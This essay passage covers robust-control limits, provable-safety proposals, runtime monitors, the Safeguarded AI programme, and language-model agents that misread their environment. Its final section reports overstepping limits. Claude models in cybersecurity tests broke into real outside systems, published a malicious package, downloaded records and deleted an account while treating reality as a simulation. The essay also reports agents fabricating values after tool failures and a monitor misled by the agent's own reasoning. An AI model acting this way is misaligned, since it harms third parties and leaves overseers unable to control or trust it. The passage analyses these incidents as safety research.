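A neural network that learns to act from camera images doesn't use these formulas, but it still has to work within the limits. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested such controllers on a simulated cart that balances a 1 m stick. The theory comes from earlier work, including *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016).

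Balancing a stick is easier while watching its top than while watching a lower point. When the stick tilts, a lower point moves less, so the controller finds it harder to tell tilting from a movement of the cart. The theory gives a minimum for how much any controller must amplify sensor noise at the worst frequency. Xu and colleagues hid the upper part of the stick from the camera and trained a network to estimate the position of the highest visible point. A second program then learned by trial and error to balance the stick from the last 200 estimates. The table shows how often it kept the stick up for ten seconds, along with the minimum amplification calculated from their formula:

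| Height of visible point | Minimum noise amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The typical position error was 0.25% of the range with colour images and 0.03% with depth images. This small difference mattered more when the visible point was lower, as the theory predicts. Training also took longer.

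They also tested controllers designed with robust control theory from a model fitted to recorded data. These usually did worse, with success rates of 76%, 57%, 26% and 0% when given the exact position. The exception was with colour images at 0.9 m, where the robust controllers succeeded 31% of the time. These controllers either balanced the stick perfectly or dropped it almost at once, depending on how far it tilted at the start.

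Sensor noise cannot explain the complete failure at 0.7 m with the exact position, because that test had no noise. In theory, a controller can balance the stick from that point. Xu and colleagues suggest that on harder problems, only nearly perfect policies earn rewards, so the program gets little useful feedback while it learns. The experiments support the theory's prediction about noise, but they also show that learning can fail well before a controller reaches the theoretical limit.

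### What the limits assume

All of these limits depend on a model of the system and its sensor, so an error in the model can change them. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how many bits a controller needs when the system's parameters are uncertain. Suppose a state grows at each step by an unpredictable factor between 3 and 3.9. If the factor were known at each step, two bits per step would be enough to stabilize the system for any value in that range. When the factor is unknown, the interval of possible states can grow by 10% per step, even if the two bits divide it in the best way.

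Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work. An engineer who is unsure how accurate a sensor is, and wants to prove that a task is impossible with it, should overestimate its accuracy. If no controller can do the task with the overestimated sensor, none can do it with the real one. An engineer setting a safety margin should instead overestimate the sensor's noise, because underestimating it makes the margin too small.

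A high ceiling is also weak evidence of safety. A ceiling of 0.79 is enough to refute a claim that a robot with the five-ray sensor avoids 99% of collisions among those obstacles, but even a ceiling of 0.999 wouldn't show that any known policy achieves 99%, or that a computer could find one that does. To guarantee good performance, engineers have to analyse a particular policy.

The limits on reward and cost are averages over the situations in the model. If the model contains no deer, they don't account for collisions with deer, and the best achievable result on a real road may be worse.

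## What can be guaranteed about an agent's effects on the world

Even if a task is possible with certain sensors, a designer still has to show that a particular agent will do it safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general way to do this for systems as different as automated cars and software that designs molecules. The paper argues that developers of dangerous AI should show quantitatively that the risk of harm is acceptably low, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to.

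### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the agent's outputs change its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where it is uncertain, include too many possibilities rather than too few. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using quantities from the world model. For example, "the robot never touches a person while moving" makes sense only if the model contains people and their positions. The verifier produces an upper bound on the probability that the agent violates the specification, assuming the world model is right.

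Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least show how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

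An agent can propose an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a small program can check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people can trust the checker without understanding how the agent works or trusting it.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of an AI as capable as humans, and that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesis machine and drones would work only with a proof of safety. Secure hardware would check each action against formal rules before allowing it.

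Even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem, but it can correctly prove something about a wrong model. For example, it could give a valid proof that a drone's route is clear on a map that lacks a newly built crane.

### The guarantee as a sum

If the agent violates its specification, there are three possible explanations. The world model was wrong, the true state was outside the error set, or both were right and the agent failed anyway. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

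P(harm) ≤ P(model wrong) + P(state outside error set) + P(verified failure)

The verified failure probability is the verifier's bound, which assumes that the model is right and the state is inside the error set. The formula holds even if the three problems tend to occur together.

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines along a corridor and must never touch a person while moving. Its world model assumes that nobody moves faster than 3 m/s. Under that model, engineers verify that the robot violates its specification on at most one trip in a billion. The error set for people's positions, which they calibrated on recorded trips, fails on one trip in 10,000. On one trip in 1,000, something happens that the model excludes, such as a child sprinting round a corner. The sum is

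0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.000000001 = 0.001100001

or about one trip in 900. A proof a thousand times stronger would reduce this by less than a millionth of its value, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would reduce it by 45%.

The real rate of contact is probably much lower, because most sprinting children won't collide with the robot, but the engineers would need evidence from outside the proof to show this. They also need observations to support the figure for the model. As with the detector tested in fog, supporting a figure of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trips without a failure, and matching the proof's one in a billion would take about three billion.

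Some model errors affect every trip. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the robot's predicted stopping distance is too short all day. A one-in-1,000 chance of such an error is a one-in-1,000 chance that the guarantee applies to none of the trips.

Other errors can arise at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, this guaranteed probability is 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. The formula requires ε to be the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, regardless of earlier errors, the guaranteed probability for a day is 14%.

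### How prediction errors grow

A small error in the starting state can grow until a prediction is useless. Suppose the error doubles every day. After t days, an initial error e₀ has become e₀ × 2ᵗ, so it reaches the largest tolerable error L when

t = log₂(L/e₀)

If the error doubles each day and a prediction is useful until its error reaches L = 1 km, an initial error of 1 m allows about ten days of useful prediction. An initial error of 1 mm allows about twenty. Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting state adds log₂ 1,000 days, or just under ten. If the error instead grew by a fixed amount each day, cutting that amount to a thousandth would extend the prediction a thousandfold.

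This calculation assumes an exact model. If influences missing from the model add 1 mm of error each day, that error doubles too. An initial error of 1 mm then allows 18.9 days of prediction, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only one more day.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that chaotic dynamics make accurate models impossible. They reply that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that in that case accurate enough models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an agent can carry out a plan by correcting course as it goes, without predicting every step in advance.

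### Effects that feedback cannot correct

When a 1 m stick balanced on end starts to fall, its tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so measuring the tilt a thousand times more accurately would extend a prediction of the fall by only 2.2 seconds. But a controller that keeps measuring the tilt can hold the stick up indefinitely, because it only has to predict as far as its next correction. A controller can keep a car in its lane or a drone at a set height in the same way.

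Feedback can prevent harm only if the agent can measure the effect and correct it in time. Suppose the hospital robot leaves a box at the top of a staircase and drives away, and someone trips over it an hour later. The robot controlled its path perfectly and touched nobody, so it met its specification. The sum of probabilities doesn't include this accident because the specification didn't cover that kind of harm.

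A released virus, a leaked password and a published message are more serious cases because they can spread or be copied. The agent would have to predict their effects before acting, and a small error in its model can make the prediction badly wrong. Suppose an agent publishes a false claim that 1,000 people read. If each reader passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, it reaches at most about 10,000 people. If the average is 1.1, it reaches about 1.3 million within 50 rounds of sharing.

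### How people and other agents respond

Testing an agent may not show how people will behave once they are used to it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, those miles no longer show how safe the car is.

Attackers make probabilities much harder to use. Suppose one input in a million breaks an assumption in the model. Ordinary users would rarely produce such an input, but an attacker with a copy of the software could try millions of inputs, find one that breaks the assumption and use it every time, so the chance that the model is wrong would be close to 100%.

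An agent's planning can also exploit errors in its model, even when no one intends harm. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 routes, and one in 1,000 looks unusually fast only because the model leaves out an obstacle. The planner will almost certainly find at least one such route and prefer it, and a verifier that uses the same model will approve it. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the model is wrong about the plans the agent chooses, because the error rate across all possible plans may be far lower.

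### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out failures from bugs in the lander's software. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for around 20% of the risk. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

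Dickson also says the advocates promise failure rates of zero. This accurately describes some of Tegmark and Omohundro's claims, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a guarantee that only bounds the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good argument for writing models down, but the assumptions in them can still be false.

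Engineering models have helped in the past. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson regards such figures as estimates rather than guarantees. The sum is consistent with both views, because it gives a guarantee only if the probabilities for the model and the error set are reliable upper bounds.

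An older objection is that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In a reply under Dickson's post, Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Even if that is right, physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

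### Narrower specifications

Biology is Dickson's best example of a system too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier also couldn't obtain the body's starting state. Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need a million times as much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the advance needed to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

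One commenter replied to Dickson that the advocates had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is much more feasible, because the machine can compare each order with a list instead of simulating a body. But the reply is only partly right, since Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. Dickson's objection still applies to that suggestion, because a list can't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has recognised.

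Software has a similar problem. Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server by sending it ordinary-looking requests. The proof would have to cover every system the program might affect. Omohundro's answer is to protect the server. If its owner proves that no request can make it reveal private data, that guarantee holds however badly an agent behaves.

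This is probably the best reply for digital harm, because it replaces a model of all possible agents with a specification for one system. However, it protects only the systems someone has verified. A third commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge.

### Conservative models

A world model can account for people without predicting exactly what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the agent to be safe under every behaviour in the set. The hospital robot's model, for example, allows people to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s.

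Suppose the robot travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs half a second and 0.25 m to stop. A person running towards it at an assumed top speed of 3 m/s could cover 1.5 m in that time, so the robot has to start braking when the person is 1.75 m away. If the engineers raise the assumed top speed to 6 m/s, to include sprinting children, this distance grows to 3.25 m. The robot will stop more often, but the model is much less likely to be wrong.

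As with error sets, the method works only if some action, such as stopping before contact, is safe under every possibility. Biologists usually couldn't rule out every harmful effect of a new DNA sequence, so a cautious verifier would reject almost all new sequences. It would also reject almost all published messages, since a reader could do almost anything with one. Conservative models therefore work much better for a robot's movements than for viruses or information.

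### Monitoring the assumptions

An agent can also check its assumptions while it operates. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that hands control to a backup system when it detects signs that the world model is inaccurate. Switching the agent off instead may be dangerous, for example in a moving car. The backup therefore needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

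Suppose the hospital robot's monitor catches nine in ten model failures in time, and the backup then prevents contact in 99% of those cases. Model errors now contribute

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

to the sum instead of 0.001. The bound on harm falls from one trip in 900 to about one in 4,800. Nearly half of what remains comes from the error set, so a better monitor alone could not reduce the bound below one in 10,000.

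The monitor can catch a false assumption only if the failure affects its measurements early enough. It might detect a child running at 5 m/s, but it would not detect worn emergency brakes until the robot needed them. Testing the brakes before each trip would solve that problem. The monitor might never detect a constant sensor bias like the buoy's.

Monitoring does little about effects the agent can no longer control. Software could detect that a false claim is spreading faster than expected, but it couldn't retrieve every copy. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorising an agent for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. This limits how long the agent can do something dangerous, but not how long the consequences last, so a box that a robot left on the stairs would still be there after the robot's authorisation expired.

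### Limits on actions

Engineers can often guarantee what an agent does more easily than what happens as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working after a set time. Verifying these limits requires a model of the device but little modeling of its surroundings, so the guarantee may not need to account for the error set. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest chips that work only in certain places, though such a chip still has to estimate its location.

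A limit on an agent's physical actions can limit their effects. If the hospital robot weighs 50 kg and can't exceed 1 m/s, it has at most 25 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 2.5 kg bag dropped from 1 m. On a level floor, this energy limit holds even if the sensors miss everyone in the corridor. It does not rule out every injury, since the robot could still knock over a frail patient.

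The effects of information have no comparable limit. A password of only a few bytes may give access to an entire hospital's records, so restricting the length of an agent's messages would achieve little. Preventing the agent from reading passwords or from contacting anyone outside the hospital would work much better, though each restriction also reduces the agent's usefulness.

Someone still has to check that the device matches the proof. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine contains the circuits that the proof describes, or whether a chatbot on a distant server is the verified one. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to enforce the rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe components that would reveal tampering. These measures could reduce the need for inspections, but only if the manufacturer builds the hardware correctly.

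### What engineers have verified

The clearest successes are in software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Expert teams tried to break into the software and failed. This is evidence that the software is secure against hacking, but it doesn't prove that the helicopter can't crash.

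The labor required has long kept formal verification from spreading. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system. AI is now making proofs much less laborious. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary AI models had to write verified code for more than 12,000 specifications. They succeeded on 27%, 44% or 82% of the tasks, depending on which of three proof languages they used.

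In early 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original data. By itself, this guarantee doesn't cover a malicious file that the compressor didn't produce.

Dickson expected major AI help against serious threats to come only with superintelligence, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for cybersecurity. Dickson's claim that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications has held up better. Ammann, whose work depends on AI-written proofs, likewise warns that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. Some of those assumptions are about hardware, and according to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

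### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. The programme originally aimed to show that the most capable AI models could be useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. By April 2025, the programme had funded nine teams to work on guarantees for particular sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

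That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went towards tools for building models and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish.

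In the revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) in May, Ammann also concludes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. By early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams were to work in eight-week cycles, with independent experts attacking the results of each cycle.

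ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so it is not conceding that physical guarantees are impossible. Cybersecurity also suits the method better, because engineers can describe a program and its permitted inputs far more completely than a street or a human body. The chance that the model is wrong can therefore be much smaller, which makes a stronger proof more useful.

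Some work on the physical world continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and begun working with companies to test its tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active a University of Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world. Ammann's plan still includes physical systems in which one guarantee covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

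## Software agents that misjudge their environment

An agent built on a language model acts on an estimate of its environment, even in software, which looks easier than a street because the agent can often read a file or a database exactly. The agent reads text, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result as more text, and repeats. Its measurements are the prompt, the files it opens, and the output of the tools (programs) it calls. The state is the true condition of the computers, accounts and services it acts on.

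Much of the environment's state is hidden from the agent. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents manage simulated customer records, the agent receives the conversation and the tools' results, but not the database itself or the user's private instructions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also counts the tools' actual code and the health of each service as hidden. A tool may reply "saved" although the database rejected the change. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls the resulting error a false transition and warns that one early in a long task can lead to many invalid actions later.

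Software designers can sometimes fix this by changing the sensor. *Aegis* (2025) proposes that whenever a tool call changes the agent's state, the reply should include the new state. The agent can then read its state from the latest reply instead of working it out from a long series of actions.

### Out-of-date readings

A tool's output describes the environment at the moment the tool ran. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but not on the screen the action reaches. Looking again doesn't always help, because looking takes time. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent had to click on a balloon drifting across a screen at 2 pixels a second. Its original click succeeded in every trial, but it failed in every trial when it restarted its reasoning from a newer image. At 4 pixels a second, both methods failed. Restarting worked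 reliably only when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. A tracker would predict where the balloon will be when the click arrives. The paper similarly recommends adjusting the pending click, which is much faster than running the language model again.

Readings can also be out of date by different amounts. After a coding agent edits a file, a text search may return the new version while an index of the program's functions still describes the old one. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) points out that the two results together describe a program that never existed.

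*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 227 simulated tasks in which an event such as a price change or a blocked route disrupts the original plan partway through. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of them. Agents often failed by repeating the old plan's tool calls without checking the state again. The score measures replanning as well as state tracking, because an agent that notices the change still has to find a new plan. Stronger models have appeared since the test.

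*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of a fresh reading. Agents worked from observations that were two steps out of date, and some agents received a refresh after four actions. On 65 matched tasks, the refresh raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points, while a refresh with its content removed raised it by 10.8 points. Chance could easily explain the 3.1-point difference, so much of the benefit may have come from the interruption.

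### Missing and false readings

A Kalman filter can skip a missing measurement because its absence is obvious, but a failed tool may return something that looks like an ordinary result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10 to 25% of such cases, depending on the prompt, agents stated a value the tool had never returned or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marked the failure, and when it did, agents reported the failure honestly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6 to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident fabrication, which began when the agent accepted bad data on first seeing it.

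Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how models respond when a tool works but its output is false. They gave 14 models a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that summarises documents, then altered the relevant part of each result. When the alterations were plausible, the false content reached the final answer in 68% of cases for search, 40% for summaries and 36% for calculations. For search, it did so in 56% of cases even when the models could answer the question correctly without a tool.

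Trusting the tool is often sensible, though. Without one, the models answered only 55% of the search questions correctly. Suppose a search engine is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's. If the two disagree and one of them is right, it is the search engine in 94% of cases. It is harder to defend how rarely the agents reported their doubts. Two of the models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96% of the calculations where they reported a false number. Yet across all models, only 4% of the search and calculation answers that contained false content included a warning.

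Telling agents to verify conflicting results cut the adoption of false calculations from 40% to 30% in six of the models. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) notes that a check may return more bad evidence, so it has to use an independent source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the system that holds the state. For example, to confirm a change to a database, the agent should inspect the database's structure rather than its own record of the change.

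### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Some agents have been wrong about whether their surroundings were real at all. The AI company Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Every prompt included the statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what the models concluded and did:

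| Model | Stated conclusion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | Broke into an outside system and downloaded files, but stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
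| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information |

Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, but when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding text, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

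The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the original run could ignore, and they had not read that there was no internet access. An agent with a strong prior belief that it is in a simulation could reasonably stay sceptical after one realistic output, but not count that output as support for the simulation, because the prior doesn't change how likely the output is in a simulation or in a real environment.

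### How much doubt is enough to stop

Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees evidence that is 20 times likelier if the setting is real. The odds of a real setting were 1 to 99 and are now 20 to 99, so

P(real) = 20/(20 + 99) ≈ 17%

The agent should still think a simulation much more likely. But suppose an action would do 100 times as much harm in a real setting as it would do good in a simulated one. If the benefit is one unit, the expected benefit is 0.83 units and the expected harm is 16.8 units, about 20 times as much, so the agent should not take the action.

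With these stakes, the break-even probability is 1/101, or just under 1%, so the action was slightly worse than doing nothing even before the evidence arrived. To justify the action afterwards, the agent would have had to start out more than 99.95% sure that it was in a simulation. If the prompt's statement made it completely certain, no evidence could change its estimate, just as no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that a model leaves out.

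A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability that the setting is real to 80%. But signs of realism are rarely independent, since a simulation detailed enough to pass one check may well pass the next. If the simulation were a perfect replica, the agent couldn't tell the two settings apart and would need an action acceptable in both.

Stopping is usually such an action, provided the agent can stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command to do so didn't work. Anthropic also replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the model discovered that its target had shut down, with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

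### Why mistaken belief is only part of the explanation

In its first account, in July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. The September assessment concludes that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

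The best evidence comes from replaying parts of the runs with altered text. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. If a mistaken belief had been the whole problem, correcting it should have changed the model's actions much more. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

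The model's stated probabilities also changed without new evidence. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. With harm 100 times the benefit, even a 2% chance would have justified stopping.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against the company's systems. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from 69% to 23%, mostly for actions that only read data, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Better state estimation would have helped only if the estimate included who had authorised what.

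The wrong conclusion could also spread to a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Relying on the agent's reasoning had given the monitor the same error, as can happen with two detectors that use the same camera.

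What the models believed remains uncertain, because their written reasoning is imperfect evidence. Tests of their internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic is also judging its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain these cases.

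Newer models did better in simulated versions of the September assessment's incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models' reasoning treated the setting as at least partly fake. This time the setting really was fake, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

### Where the analogy with control theory fails

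A Kalman filter for a company's servers, their programs and their users would need dynamics, a measurement model and noise covariances that nobody can write down. Researchers are trying to learn the dynamics instead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict an agent's next observation in seven kinds of environment, including websites and command lines. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model inferred the structure of seven small test worlds from records of actions and observations alone. But a prediction without a reliable error covariance is of limited use for detecting faults, because the agent has no innovation covariance S with which to judge whether a tool's output is too far from the prediction.

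Tool errors also don't behave like random noise. They can change with a software update, and an attacker can choose them. An engineer can inspect the formula for a Kalman filter's gain, but the weight a language model gives to each source is hard to state in advance. The six models that Yang and colleagues tested adopted a false calculation 40% of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups also differed in which tools the models could use, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

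A language-model agent usually has no explicit belief state, only a growing record of text. *Belief-State Engine* argues that no amount of reasoning over that record can replace a proper Bayesian update. Some designs therefore have the agent write down its beliefs. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one part of an agent to describe the state in words with stated probabilities, and another part to choose actions. *Beyond Memory* (2026) has agents maintain and check an explicit description of the current world. Its method gave the best overall results on all four benchmarks, with relative gains of up to 38% over the strongest alternative. This is good evidence that explicit beliefs help agents finish tasks, but it doesn't show that the probabilities attached to those beliefs are accurate enough to base a safety margin on.

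The separation principle fails here too. A Kalman filter estimates the buoy's position without using the controller's goal, so the goal can't bias the estimate. In most language-model agents, the same network interprets the evidence and pursues the task, and in the 2026 incidents the task appears to have distorted the interpretation.

The argument about two states with the same measurements still applies, because it needs no equations for the dynamics or the noise. If an agent can't distinguish a simulated network from a real one, its designers can still make its actions harmless in both by cutting the connection to the outside. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But whether the agent is isolated is also part of the state, and the people running these tests wrongly believed it was.
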